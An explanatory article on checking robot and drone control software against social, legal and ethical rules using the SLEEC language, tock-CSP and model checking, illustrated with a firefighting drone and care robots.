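# Checking Robot and Drone Software Designs Against Social, Legal and Ethical Rules

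## What is checked, and against what

Checking robot software against social, legal and ethical rules is a branch of formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish what a program can and cannot do. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers write down how a robot or drone must behave towards the people around it, in rules exact enough for a computer to process. Engineers model the machine's control software, and a tool searches the model for any behaviour that breaks a rule. This can happen before anyone builds the machine. The best-developed version of the method comes from researchers at York and Toronto, who call their rules SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural.

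*Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro et al., 2025) applies the method to a firefighting drone. The drone watches a warehouse with a thermal camera, locates any fire with a depth camera for a remote human operator, and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. It reports a fire by sending video, which may show bystanders near the warehouse. One rule therefore requires the drone to sound an alarm within two seconds of starting its camera if a person is nearby, to warn them that it is filming. Another rule forbids it to fly home for five minutes after the alarm sounds, because the operators may be standing at its home base and it should not land among them with its alarm sounding.

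An engineer who says a drone "follows its rules" could mean three things: that the rules express what people actually want, that the design of the control software obeys the rules as written, or that the drone in flight behaves as the design does. Each claim can be true while the other two are false, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

A computer can detect that two rules conflict, but people have to decide which is right and whether the rules express what they want. Getir Yaman and colleagues also give a rule that conflicts with the alarm rule. When a person is nearby, the drone should skip the alarm and go home, because a loud alarm beside someone, probably a firefighter, is antisocial. This second rule stops applying when the air temperature passes 35 °C, on the reasoning that such heat means a fire is close and a fire matters more than a bystander's privacy. But a hot afternoon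 can reach 35 °C without a fire, so people also have to judge whether air temperature is a fair indicator of one.

Formal verification is good at checking whether the design obeys the rules, which is a mathematical question that a computer can answer.

Whether the built machine behaves like the design is again an empirical question. If the drone's vision software fails to spot the bystander, the reading for "person nearby" is false and the alarm stays silent, even though the control software has done exactly what its design prescribes. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind from space robotics, in which researchers checked a debris-grasping robotic arm against 20 requirements, in simulation and on a physical testbed. Hardware limits caused problems for some requirements that had looked satisfied in simulation.

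Webster, Fisher and colleagues state in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* that a check on a pilotless aircraft is more useful the closer the model is to the real control system and the closer the logical formula is to what the regulation means. For their own study, they assumed that standard software engineering had made the aircraft's control system match the model. That is a reasonable way to divide the work, provided someone makes sure that the system does match.

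### Searching every possible run

A design model describes control software as a set of states and the steps between them. The drone's model begins in a state where it reads the wind and the temperature. If the wind is not strong and the temperature is above 35 °C, it moves to a recording state and starts the camera. In that state, it checks for people and checks its battery once a second. It sounds the alarm if someone is near and returns home if the battery runs critically low.

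A trace is the sequence of events in one possible run of such a model. "Camera starts, person nearby, alarm sounds" is a short trace. A formal rule is a requirement with one exact meaning, so every trace either obeys it or breaks it, with no need for interpretation. A model checker is a program that explores every state the model can reach, searching for a trace that breaks the rule. If it finds one, it prints that trace, which is called the counterexample.

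The drone's design satisfies the two-second alarm rule but violates the five-minute rule. In the counterexample, the wind is light and the thermometer reads 36 °C, so the drone starts its camera. A person is nearby and the battery is not sufficiently charged, so the alarm sounds. One second later the battery becomes critical and the drone flies home, four minutes and 59 seconds too soon. Warning a bystander and going home on a low battery are each sensible, but together they break the rule, which is easy to miss when reading the design one piece at a time.

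Testing might well have missed it. A tester would have to fly the drone near a person and have the battery give out within five minutes of the alarm, and a hundred flights on a full battery would all look fine. *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues, 2025) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 remark that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Model checking searches exhaustively, so it can show the absence of bugs, at least within the model. It is also the most popular formal technique in robotics, used in 130 of the 181 papers in the survey, which covers 2007 to 2024.

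Engineers often value the counterexample more than the verdict. In the *Turing Lecture* by Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis, who founded the field in 1981, Clarke remarks that some people use model checking only for the counterexamples. The trace shows the drone's designers the second at which things go wrong, so they don't have to hunt for the fault as they would if the answer were only "no".

A "yes" applies only to the model and to the rule as worded. When Getir Yaman and colleagues had a group of experts revise the drone's rules, the experts narrowed the five-minute ban so that it applied only while the battery was charged. The unchanged design, which had failed the original rule, passed the revised one. The revision was arguably an improvement, since few people would want a drone with a low battery to hover for five minutes out of courtesy.

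Exhaustive search also takes computing time, which grows fast as the model gets larger. A state is one complete setting of everything the model keeps track of. If the model tracks ten yes/no variables, such as whether the camera is on and whether a person is near, it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, which a computer can check almost instantly. Thirty yes/no variables give 2³⁰ states, about a billion, and each further variable doubles the number. The states of components that run side by side also multiply. Together, *n* components with *m* states each may have *m*ⁿ states, so ten components with ten states each can reach ten billion.

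This is the state explosion problem. Emerson and colleagues estimate that plain enumeration, which stores each state separately, can handle about a million states. Model checkers have since handled far more for many kinds of system by representing large sets of states compactly, but under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method avoids the explosion in the worst case.

Time limits increase the number of states. If the model's clock ticks once a second, a five-minute ban lasts 300 ticks, and the readings for people, temperature and battery may change at every tick. Numeric readings also need a finite range, because a thermometer that could return any whole number would by itself give the model infinitely many states.

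The main remedy is abstraction, which means leaving out whatever does not matter to the rule. The drone's model includes the fact that a person is nearby, but not how the vision software determined this. With models this simple, Getir Yaman and colleagues needed 14 seconds to check the drone against two rules and 863 seconds to check a second, larger robot against four, on a server with two terabytes of memory. Those times are acceptable for a check that runs during development. But engineers must use other means to establish every detail about the machine that they leave out of the model.

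### Why rules about people are harder to handle

An ordinary safety requirement for a robot usually sets a limit on a measurable physical quantity. Farrell and colleagues describe an example from a simulated warehouse competition, where an overhead gantry robot had to keep a minimum distance from a human operator. The limit came from standards for robots that work beside people.

By comparison, the larger robot just mentioned has a rule about opening curtains. It is an assistive-dressing robot that helps a physically impaired person at home put on a gown or coat, and it also watches for falls and works the curtains. When the user asks for the curtains to be opened, the robot must open them within 60 seconds. If the user is underdressed, it must instead refuse within 30 seconds, but if the user's distress is above a medium level, it must open them after all. Even this rule about curtains contains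 two exceptions, the second of which overrides the first, as well as time limits and two judgements about the user's condition.

The judgements, such as how distressed a person is, differ most from what a conventional specification contains. No sensor measures distress directly. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest that a robot might infer it from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. The rule then treats the result as a value on a scale, and the model checker does not test whether that value is accurate. If the inference is poor, a robot whose design passed every check may still open the curtains when the person wants them shut.

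Another difficulty is that nobody knows when to stop adding exceptions. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) cites Alan Turing's 1950 observation that no set of rules can describe what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance, and lists deciding when a rule set is sufficient among the field's open problems.

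*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), which presents a tool for debugging social, legal and ethical rules, notes that lawyers, ethicists and philosophers often write them, with different goals and sometimes little technical background. Getir Yaman and colleagues recruited five experts for their two robots, from fields ranging from law and moral psychology to engineering. The third robot that recurs in this literature, from the ALMI project, is a mobile home-care robot with an arm. It helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook a simple meal, and calls for help if the person falls. The Normative Requirements Repository's entry *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* lists four people who devised the robot's rules: a computer scientist, an engineer, a social and moral psychologist, and a specialist in moral psychology and law.

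Safety requirements can also have exceptions, deadlines and several authors, so they differ from social, legal and ethical rules partly in degree. But a lawyer's privacy rule and a psychologist's rule about distress can each be sound and still conflict, so that no robot could follow both. The method therefore checks the rules for conflicts before it checks any robot against them.

### How the method developed

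Checking autonomous machines against rules written for people began with aviation. In 2011 Webster and colleagues modelled the control system of a pilotless aircraft and checked it against three of Britain's Rules of the Air, including the duty to turn right when another aircraft approaches head-on. In 2014 a follow-up, *Generating certification evidence for autonomous unmanned aircraft*, extended the approach to 23 properties, some drawn from notions of good airmanship rather than the rulebook.

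Aviation already had written rules, but somebody has to write them for a care robot. In 2022, a group at York published a procedure for turning broad principles such as autonomy or privacy into specific rules. In 2023, Getir Yaman and four co-authors presented the first tool, SLEECVAL, which finds rules that conflict with or duplicate one another. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic...* (2024) added an automated check of a robot's design against the rules. The full framework, with its mathematical definitions and the drone and dressing-robot studies, came out in 2025.

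By 2026 the method was settled enough for Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti (2026) to write a tutorial on it, *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering*, for FM 2026, the main international symposium on formal methods. The tutorial uses the dressing robot as its worked example. Other groups also use the rules. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) applies them to firefighting drones during operation.

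### The order of the work

Calinescu and colleagues divide the work into five stages and expect teams to move back and forth between them. If a team cannot complete a stage even after revising the earlier ones, it should cancel the robot, and they regard that as a good outcome, since it keeps a machine that could violate human norms out of use. With the stages split a little more finely, and with the evidence for an outside assessor added at the end, the order is this:

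1. Developers list the robot's capabilities, meaning the things it can sense or do that bear on people, such as filming, sounding an alarm or detecting a fall.
2. Lawyers, ethicists, users and engineers turn broad principles into rules about those capabilities, each in the form "when ... then ... unless ...".
3. A tool translates every rule into tock-CSP, a formal language with a built-in clock, which fixes exactly which traces the rule allows.
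4. Tools search the rules for conflicts, redundancies and gaps, and the authors repair what the tools find.
5. Engineers draw the control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and a tool translates the diagram into tock-CSP as well.
6. A model checker compares the design with each rule. If it returns a counterexample, the engineers change the design, or the authors reconsider the rule.
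7. Engineers carry the verified design over to the running robot, by generating code from it, by adding software that blocks forbidden actions during operation, or both.
8. The developers present the results to an assessor as part of an assurance case, a structured argument that the robot meets its requirements.

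## Writing principles and laws as checkable rules

Almost everyone agrees that a care robot should respect its user's autonomy, but this principle isn't expressed in terms of what a robot can sense or do. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the York procedure for turning such principles into rules for a particular machine. Calinescu and colleagues apply the procedure to the ALMI home-care robot and use the principle of autonomy to derive a rule about calling for help.

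### From autonomy to an emergency call

The ALMI developers begin by listing their robot's capabilities, such as detecting a person lying on the floor and calling emergency support. Townsend and colleagues start with principles instead, but the order matters little because each list changes the other. For example, a camera makes privacy relevant, and a robot that can tell when someone is unwell should also be able to get help.

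Townsend and colleagues draw their principles partly from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven basic duties, including fidelity, justice and avoiding harm, without ranking them. They add principles such as autonomy and privacy from medical ethics and human rights, and consult professional codes, religious texts and the people who will live with the robot. One principle can lead to very different duties. In adult care, dignity might mean calling a user "Professor" or "Rabbi" if they prefer it, keeping their personal information confidential, letting them make their own tea, and leaving doors open so they can move around.

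Stakeholders then choose a proxy for each principle. They choose assent as the proxy for autonomy because a robot can ask a question and recognise a "yes". Assent is much narrower than autonomy, and Townsend and colleagues accept that rules capture only some features of a principle.

Next, the stakeholders go through the capabilities and ask how each one could serve or harm each proxy. This can change the machine's design. For example, the ALMI team added a capability called `humanAssents`, which uses voice recognition, so that the robot could check whether a fallen user agrees to a call. For the dressing robot, the same exercise justified a voice-only call to the support team, since the user might be undressed.

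With the capabilities named, the stakeholders can write a first version of the rule:

`when HumanOnFloor then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

This protects the user from harm but ignores their wishes. Someone who has slipped, feels fine and wants no fuss would get an emergency call anyway. The stakeholders therefore add a defeater:

`unless (not humanAssents) then not CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`

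Without the user's assent, the robot must now refrain from calling for four minutes. (An unconscious user can't assent either, a flaw that later checks on the rule set bring out.)

*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes every SLEEC rule as one default rule followed by any number of "hedge clauses". Each new clause may undermine another principle, so the stakeholders ask the same questions again about the longer rule. The dressing robot's curtain rule began with opening the curtains on request, which served autonomy. It then gained an exception for an undressed user, to protect privacy, and another for a distressed user, to address the harm that a refusal might cause.

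When principles conflict, no formula settles which should take priority, so stakeholders rate the severity of each harm as high, moderate or low and decide what matters most in that setting. *Normative conflict resolution through human-autonomous agent interaction* (2025) describes a care robot that gives medication, where respecting the user's autonomy can conflict with preventing harm. The right action depends on whether the medication is critical and how urgently the user needs it, and the stakeholders write defeaters to match.

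The process ends when another round would add no confidence. Deciding when that point has come is a matter of judgment, so two competent teams could well end up with different rules. Townsend and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say that people may have to live with some moral conflicts. The most useful product may be the record of which principles each clause helps and harms, because it lets a critic see exactly which trade-off to dispute.

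### The SLEEC language

The rules above are already in the SLEEC language, which the York researchers developed together with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. Authors can write it in SLEEC-TK, a free editor and checker. A specification has two blocks. The definitions block names everything that the rules may mention, as in these examples from the firefighting drone:

| Kind | Examples | Meaning |
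|---|---|---|
| Event | `CameraStart`, `BatteryCritical`, `GoHome` | Something that happens at an instant: a person's request, a signal from a component, or an action by the drone |
| Measure | `personNearby` (true or false), `temperature` (a number), `windSpeed` (light, moderate or strong) | A value the drone can read whenever it needs to |
| Constant | `ALARM_DEADLINE` | A fixed setting, which authors may leave open until deployment |

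The rules block comes second. Getir Yaman and colleagues write the drone's alarm rule as follows:

`Rule2 when CameraStart and personNearby then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds`

The part after "when" is the trigger, which consists of one event and, optionally, a condition on measures. The part after "then" is the response, and "within" sets its deadline. Without a deadline, an alarm an hour later would satisfy the rule. The drone reads `personNearby` only when the camera starts, so a bystander who walks up a minute later gets no warning. Warning that person too requires a second rule with a different trigger.

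The loudspeaker might be broken, or another rule might forbid the alarm. A variant called Rule2_a therefore adds `otherwise GoHome`, which sends the drone home if the two seconds run out. A fallback can have its own deadline, which starts when the first one expires. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that must examine a patient within 30 minutes, or otherwise visit them within the next five.

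The word "within" works differently in a prohibition:

`Rule3 when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes`

Here it gives the length of the ban.

The last of the drone's rules has two defeaters:

`Rule4 when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35`

The first defeater replaces the alarm with a flight home. The second has no "then", so above 35 °C it cancels the response without replacing it, and the rule does not constrain what the drone does.

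It is easy to forget how little an "unless" without a "then" requires. The dressing robot has this rule about falls:

`when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes unless not assentToSupportCalls unless emergency`

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain the rule as requiring the user's assent to a call except in an emergency, but under their own definitions it is much weaker. If the user refuses, the rule stops requiring a call but does not forbid one. In an emergency, it requires nothing. A robot that phoned against the user's wishes would pass, and so would one that left the user on the floor in an emergency. To match their explanation, the rule would need a separate response for each exception: a ban on calling if the user refuses, and a call within a minute in an emergency. The ALMI rule does state the ban explicitly.

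### When two exceptions apply

Researchers also disagree about what a chain of exceptions means. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) begins with the meaning of a single "unless." The sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that Ana attends if she isn't in Rome. Many people would also conclude that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome. But the speaker could add, without contradiction, that Ana may join remotely from Rome. By the philosopher Paul Grice's test, the sentence therefore only suggests the second conclusion, which is not part of its meaning.

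Troquard and colleagues therefore follow the logician W. V. O. Quine and define "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ, or "if not ψ, then φ". The phrase "in which case χ" adds a second condition, ψ → χ. Under this definition too, an "unless" with no stated alternative leaves open what happens when ψ is true.

They then nest the exceptions. For a rule with trigger C₀, response O₀, and two exceptions C₁ and C₂ with responses O₁ and O₂, they get:

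- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ → O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ → O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ → O₂

The second exception matters only if the first one holds. Getir Yaman and colleagues instead test the last exception first, and if it holds, it decides the outcome whether or not the earlier ones hold. For the drone's Rule4, the two readings give these results once the camera starts:

| Person nearby? | Above 35 °C? | Getir Yaman and colleagues | Troquard and colleagues |
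|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound alarm | Sound alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home | Go home |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| No | Yes | Nothing required | Sound alarm |

The two readings differ when it is hot and nobody is near. The curtain rule, which both groups use as an example, doesn't show the difference, because either reading requires opening the curtains for a user who is dressed and distressed. In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues mention the other way of bracketing the exceptions as a possible alternative. Moving a team's rules from one group's tools to the other's could change what the rules require, even if their wording stays the same.

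Ordinary logic-programming software can run the logical version on the robot, deriving what the robot ought to do from its current sensor readings. This version also allows joint obligations, such as keeping the curtains closed and saying why. But it doesn't represent time, so it leaves out deadlines. Working out whether a set of rules implies a given obligation is also coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

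In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose dropping "unless" altogether, arguing that it causes logical inconsistencies when treated as a connective. They rewrite the curtain rule as a sequence: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else if the user is not highly distressed, leave them closed; else open them. This gives the same behaviour as the nested formula and is hard for a programmer to misread. The rewriting negates both conditions, changing "undressed" to "dressed" and "highly distressed" to "not highly distressed", so simply replacing "unless" with "else if" would produce a different rule.

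The lawyers and ethicists who helped to design SLEEC strongly preferred its "unless" wording to if-then-else, because they found rules with several exceptions easier to read that way. It seems sensible to let them keep "unless" and have the tool show the resulting table of cases, since a lawyer can check four rows more reliably than a chain of brackets.

### Putting numbers on "dressed" and "distressed"

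Whatever the wording, authors still have to decide when a person counts as undressed. Assadi and Inverardi use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. The user gives each type of garment a value, which in their example is 1 for a dress, 0.8 for sleepwear, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, and 0.4 for a top. The robot adds up the values for the different kinds of garment and compares the total with the user's threshold, here 0.8. A shirt and trousers total 0.9, so the user counts as dressed. In another example, the user is undressed because one sock and a hat total only 0.23.

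Distress takes more work. The robot measures age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, and computes how well each reading fits labels such as "medium" or "high". A table of rules assigns a distress level to each combination of labels: 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high. Each rule gets a weight *w*, equal to the fit of its worst-fitting reading, and the final score is the weighted average:

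D* = Σ(Dᵢ × wᵢ) / Σwᵢ

Suppose one rule for medium distress and one for high distress both apply, each with weight 0.5. The score is (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1 = 0.65. Assadi and Inverardi set the threshold for "highly distressed" at 0.6, so the robot would open the curtains.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has shown that a score of 0.65 corresponds to a person in serious distress. A fast heartbeat, for example, may come from climbing the stairs. The robot must still make a yes-or-no decision, so the method only moves the sharp boundary to the threshold. But the threshold is a number that the user can inspect and change, while the boundary might otherwise be hidden in the perception software. This seems especially useful for clothing, where people's standards differ.

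### What five experts could and could not write

To find out whether the language could express what specialists want, Getir Yaman and colleagues asked their five experts to write rules for the drone and the dressing robot. The experts first worked alone and then negotiated. The researchers encouraged them to imagine capabilities the robots did not yet have, to test the language on a wider range of concerns.

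The experts wrote 13 rules for the drone. The researchers added four and found that eight of the 17 matched the capabilities in the drone's design model. For the dressing robot, six of the experts' 14 rules matched. The other eight relied on imagined capabilities, such as choosing clothes to suit the user's culture and gender. Given the instructions, these proportions are weak evidence about the language, but they show how much of a rule set a design check can leave unchecked. A model that doesn't include choosing clothes can't be tested against a rule about that choice.

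The experts found the language intuitive but had to change some of their rules to fit it. They could not write a permanent prohibition because every "not" needs a time limit. Getir Yaman and colleagues imposed this restriction because a ban without an end would permanently disable a capability, but a rule writer would want a permanent ban for some rules about people.

The experts also couldn't require two actions in one response. Their rules contain events with names like `InformBystanderAndSprayWater`, apparently to get around this restriction. This works on paper, but it treats two actions as a single instant, so the rule can't express which comes first or what should happen if the drone manages only one.

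The study's five participants also had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with exact times. This probably improved the rules, since a psychologist and an engineer may interpret "a few minutes" quite differently. But the study was small, and the researchers who ran it had also designed the language. The study shows that specialists can use SLEEC with some help, but not how well a team would do on its own.

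### Turning legal wording into rules

Legal texts contain many deliberately open phrases because legislators write for people who can use judgement and courts that can review it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must report a personal data breach to the regulator "without undue delay" and, where feasible, within 72 hours. A SLEEC rule needs a number, and 72 hours is the obvious choice. But an operator who could easily have reported after two hours and waited for 70 would satisfy the rule and arguably break the law. A 24-hour limit would catch more of these cases, but it would also flag some lawful delays. Rule authors can put off the decision by using a constant, but they must give it a value before the model checker can run.

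"Reasonable" is harder, because it doesn't even specify what to measure. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects carers who act for someone unable to decide, provided that they first took "reasonable steps" to establish whether the person could decide. For a care robot, the people writing the rule would have to list those steps. They might require the robot to ask twice, wait 30 seconds and then contact a relative. Each step can be written as an event with a deadline, but together the steps express one team's opinion of what is reasonable in the situations it thought of.

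Cross-references in legislation cause a different problem. Townsend and colleagues include a rule, based on the then-proposed EU AI Act, that the robot must inform the user when it uses emotion recognition to detect distress. The Act passed in 2024 keeps this duty, but it defines "emotion recognition system" in a separate article and refers to the GDPR for how the data must be handled. A SLEEC rule can mention only events and measures, so the people writing it must follow each reference and write out what they find. They must also decide whether the definition covers their robot. The Act's recitals exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue, but a robot may estimate distress from both heart rate and facial expression. If the law changes, somebody has to find every rule that depended on the old text.

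Legal exceptions fit the language better because most can be written as "unless" clauses. But the robot must be able to read the condition. For example, the GDPR's duty to inform people about the use of their data does not apply if they already have the information, so a robot that relies on this exception needs a record of whom it has told.

Some legal duties don't fit the form of a SLEEC rule. Townsend and colleagues list "collect only minimum personal information" among their rules, but it has no "when" and applies at all times. To express it in SLEEC, an author would have to attach it to particular events, such as the start of a recording, and specify the minimum for each one.

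### Help from language models

People who write rules leave out what seems too obvious to mention. In an example from Feng and colleagues, when the battery is low, one rule requires the robot to mute its notifications and another requires it to send the user a warning. A person sees that the robot can't usefully do both, but a checking tool treats `MuteNotifications` and `SendUserWarning` as unrelated names and reports no conflict.

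The RAINCOAT method uses a language model to supply the missing common sense. The model reads the names and descriptions of the capabilities and proposes relations between them. For example, it might propose that one event contradicts another or must happen before it, or that two measures can't both be true. GPT-4 correctly proposed that muting and warning contradict each other. A wrong relation could create a false conflict or hide a real one, so a separate program removes logically inconsistent proposals and stakeholders review the rest. Feng and colleagues tried their method with five non-technical stakeholders on several real-world cases and report that it was effective.

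GPT-4 is now an old model, and its successors would probably make fewer mistakes of this kind. Human review is still needed because some relations depend on what the writers meant. For example, whether "client" and "patient" mean the same person depends on the clinic.

*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses language models at a later stage, to help people understand and fix the problems that a checker finds in their rules. This addresses the five experts' request for explanations of why two rules conflict. In both systems, people still write the rules and choose between the principles behind them.

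## Giving each rule an exact meaning in time

Two research groups can read the same chain of exceptions differently, so each rule needs a single agreed reading before a computer can check it. Getir Yaman and colleagues provide one with equations that translate every SLEEC rule into tock-CSP. CSP (communicating sequential processes) is a notation for interacting systems that Tony Hoare introduced in 1978. It describes a system as a process, which determines which events may happen next at each moment. Tock-CSP adds an event, `tock`, to mark the passing of one unit of time. The meaning of a rule is then the set of traces that its process allows.

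### The notation

Ordinary events take no time, so time passes only when `tock` happens. The drone's rules need only a few operators:

- Prefix: `SoundAlarm → Skip` allows any amount of time to pass, then the alarm, and then ends. (`Skip` is the process that ends at once.)
- Input: `personNearby?p → Skip` reads a measure, stores its value as `p` and ends.
- Choice: `(SoundAlarm → Skip) □ (GoHome → Skip)` allows either event.
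- Wait: `Wait(300)` allows nothing but 300 tocks and then ends.
- Sequence: `Wait(300) ; (GoHome → Skip)` runs the first process until it ends and then the second.
- Deadline: `2 ◀ (SoundAlarm → Skip)` allows at most two tocks before the alarm.
- Timed interrupt: `(SoundAlarm → Skip) △₂ (GoHome → Skip)` allows the alarm until two tocks have passed. If it hasn't sounded by then, the second process takes over.
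- Parallel: `Rule2 |[SoundAlarm]| Rule3` runs two processes side by side, and the alarm can sound only when both allow it. This is how a tool looks for conflicts between rules.

### Rule2, line by line

Every rule becomes a Trigger process followed by a Monitoring process, and the pair repeats for ever. This is the translation of Rule2, which requires an alarm within two seconds if the camera starts with a person nearby (with shorter variable names than in the original):

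```
Rule2 = TriggerRule2 ; MonitoringRule2 ; Rule2

TriggerRule2 =
  let MTrigger = 0 ◀ (personNearby?p →
                   if p == true then Skip else TriggerRule2)
  within CameraStart → MTrigger
         □ SoundAlarm → TriggerRule2

MonitoringRule2 = 2 ◀ (SoundAlarm → Skip)
```

The first line is the loop: wait for the trigger, enforce the response, start again.

In the Trigger process, `let` defines a helper called `MTrigger`, and `within` introduces the process that uses it. (This `within` is unrelated to the deadlines in SLEEC rules.) When the camera starts, `MTrigger` reads `personNearby`. The deadline of 0 means that no tock can occur between the camera starting and this reading. If somebody is nearby, the Trigger process ends and Monitoring begins. Otherwise, Trigger goes back to waiting for the camera.

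The line beginning `□ SoundAlarm` lets the drone sound its alarm at other times and for other reasons. Without it, Rule2 would forbid every alarm that did not follow the filming of a bystander. An alarm sounded before filming doesn't count towards the duty, so a drone that sounds its alarm one second before starting the camera has to sound it again afterwards.

The last line defines the duty. After two tocks without an alarm, the process allows only the alarm, not a third tock. If the drone's design can reach a third tock before the alarm, it has a trace that the rule lacks and so breaks the rule.

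### Adding a fallback and exceptions

Rule2_a sends the drone home if the alarm hasn't sounded in time. Its translation is:

```
Rule2_a = TriggerRule2_a ; MonitoringRule2_a ; Rule2_a

TriggerRule2_a =
  let MTrigger = 0 ◀ (personNearby?p →
                   if p == true then Skip else TriggerRule2_a)
  within CameraStart → MTrigger
         □ SoundAlarm → TriggerRule2_a
         □ GoHome → TriggerRule2_a

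MonitoringRule2_a = (SoundAlarm → Skip) △₂ (GoHome → Skip)
```

The Trigger process has one new line, which allows the drone to fly home before the trigger occurs. The line is needed because flying home is now part of the response. In the Monitoring process, a timed interrupt replaces the deadline. The alarm satisfies the rule for the first two tocks, and after that only flying home satisfies it.

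The rule is stricter than it looks in some ways and looser in others. A drone that detects a broken loudspeaker and immediately turns for home breaks the rule, because the process doesn't allow `GoHome` until two tocks have passed. A drone that sounds the alarm late, after three seconds, also breaks it. But a drone that neither sounds the alarm nor turns for home, and just carries on filming, never breaks it, because the fallback has no deadline of its own.

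Rule4, with its exceptions for a nearby person and for heat, becomes:

```
Rule4 = TriggerRule4 ; MonitoringRule4 ; Rule4

TriggerRule4 = CameraStart → Skip
               □ SoundAlarm → TriggerRule4
               □ GoHome → TriggerRule4

MonitoringRule4 =
  let Monitoring1 = SoundAlarm → Skip
      Monitoring2 = GoHome → Skip
      Monitoring3 = Skip
  within 0 ◀ (personNearby?p →
         0 ◀ (temperature?t →
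         if t > 35 then Monitoring3
         else if p == true then Monitoring2
         else Monitoring1))
```

The trigger has no condition, so the Trigger process ends as soon as the camera starts. The Monitoring process defines one small process for each possible outcome: sound the alarm, go home, or do nothing in particular. It then reads both measures before any time passes and picks an outcome. The process tests the rule's last exception first, so heat overrides everything else.

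SLEEC-TK writes all of this automatically. According to *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic*, the tool regenerates the processes each time an author saves the rules, and it has been tried on 199 rules in seven files. The translator is about 700 lines of code, with one function for each function in the published equations. Getir Yaman and colleagues trust it because of this close match, tests that cover the whole syntax, and worked examples, rather than a proof. That seems adequate for a program this small, but it shows only that the tool follows the equations. Rule authors still have to check whether the equations match what they meant.

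### From minutes to tocks

SLEEC-TK makes one tock equal to one second and converts every duration to tocks. The drone's five-minute ban on going home becomes `Wait(300)`. The experts who wrote rules for the drone required an efficiency test within 24 hours of a full charge, which is 86,400 tocks.

Long durations make checking slower, so a longer tock can help. Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest using the greatest common divisor of the durations involved, although they had not built this into their tool. For example, the dressing robot must normally dress an underdressed user within two minutes, but within 90 seconds if the room is below 19 °C and within 60 seconds if it is below 17 °C. The greatest common divisor is 30 seconds, so replacing one-second tocks with 30-second tocks would shrink the deadlines from 120, 90 and 60 tocks to four, three and two.

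Counting time in tocks makes rules less precise. A deadline of two tocks allows anything that happens before the third, so if the trigger comes just after one tock, almost three full units can pass before the deadline runs out. With a one-second tock, an alarm 2.9 seconds after the camera starts can satisfy "within 2 seconds". With a 30-second tock, the robot could take nearly 90 seconds to dress someone in a cold room and still meet its 60-second deadline. Bans can instead end too early, because 300 one-second tocks can pass in barely more than 299 seconds. An error of one second rarely matters for rules about people, but an error of 30 seconds might.

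### When the robot reads its measures

The Monitoring process reads the measures in a rule's exceptions only once, at the same instant as the trigger. This is harmless for air temperature but can be a serious problem for a person's wishes.

The ALMI home-care robot's rule about falls bans an emergency call for four minutes if the user does not assent. Under these equations, the robot reads `humanAssents` at the instant it detects the fall, before it can have asked the user. If the measure is false until the user says yes, the exception applies to everyone who falls, and the rule bans the call even for a user who asks for one ten seconds later. To avoid this, the rule could be triggered by the user's answer instead of by the fall, with a fallback for a user who never answers.

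One of the dressing robot's rules handles the timing better. If the user abandons dressing, the robot has two minutes to get their agreement to try again. If it fails to get agreement, it must call support, unless the user does not assent to a call. The exception belongs to this fallback, so its process starts only when the two minutes are up. The robot therefore reads the user's assent when the call becomes due.

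A model checker needs a finite range for each numeric measure, and that range can also change what a rule does. SLEEC-TK gives numeric measures a default range, which users can override. Getir Yaman and colleagues mention 0 to 35 as an example. If temperature had that range, Rule4's last exception could never apply, because it needs a reading above 35. Rule writers should check that each measure's range extends past every threshold their rules set for it.

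### Duties that silence cannot break

Rule1 is Rule2 without the deadline. When the camera starts and a person is nearby, the drone must sound its alarm. The rule's Monitoring process is `SoundAlarm → Skip`, and a prefix allows any number of tocks to pass before its event. The check looks for a finite trace that the rule doesn't allow, but Rule1 allows the drone to film a bystander in silence for any finite time, so no design can break it by staying silent.

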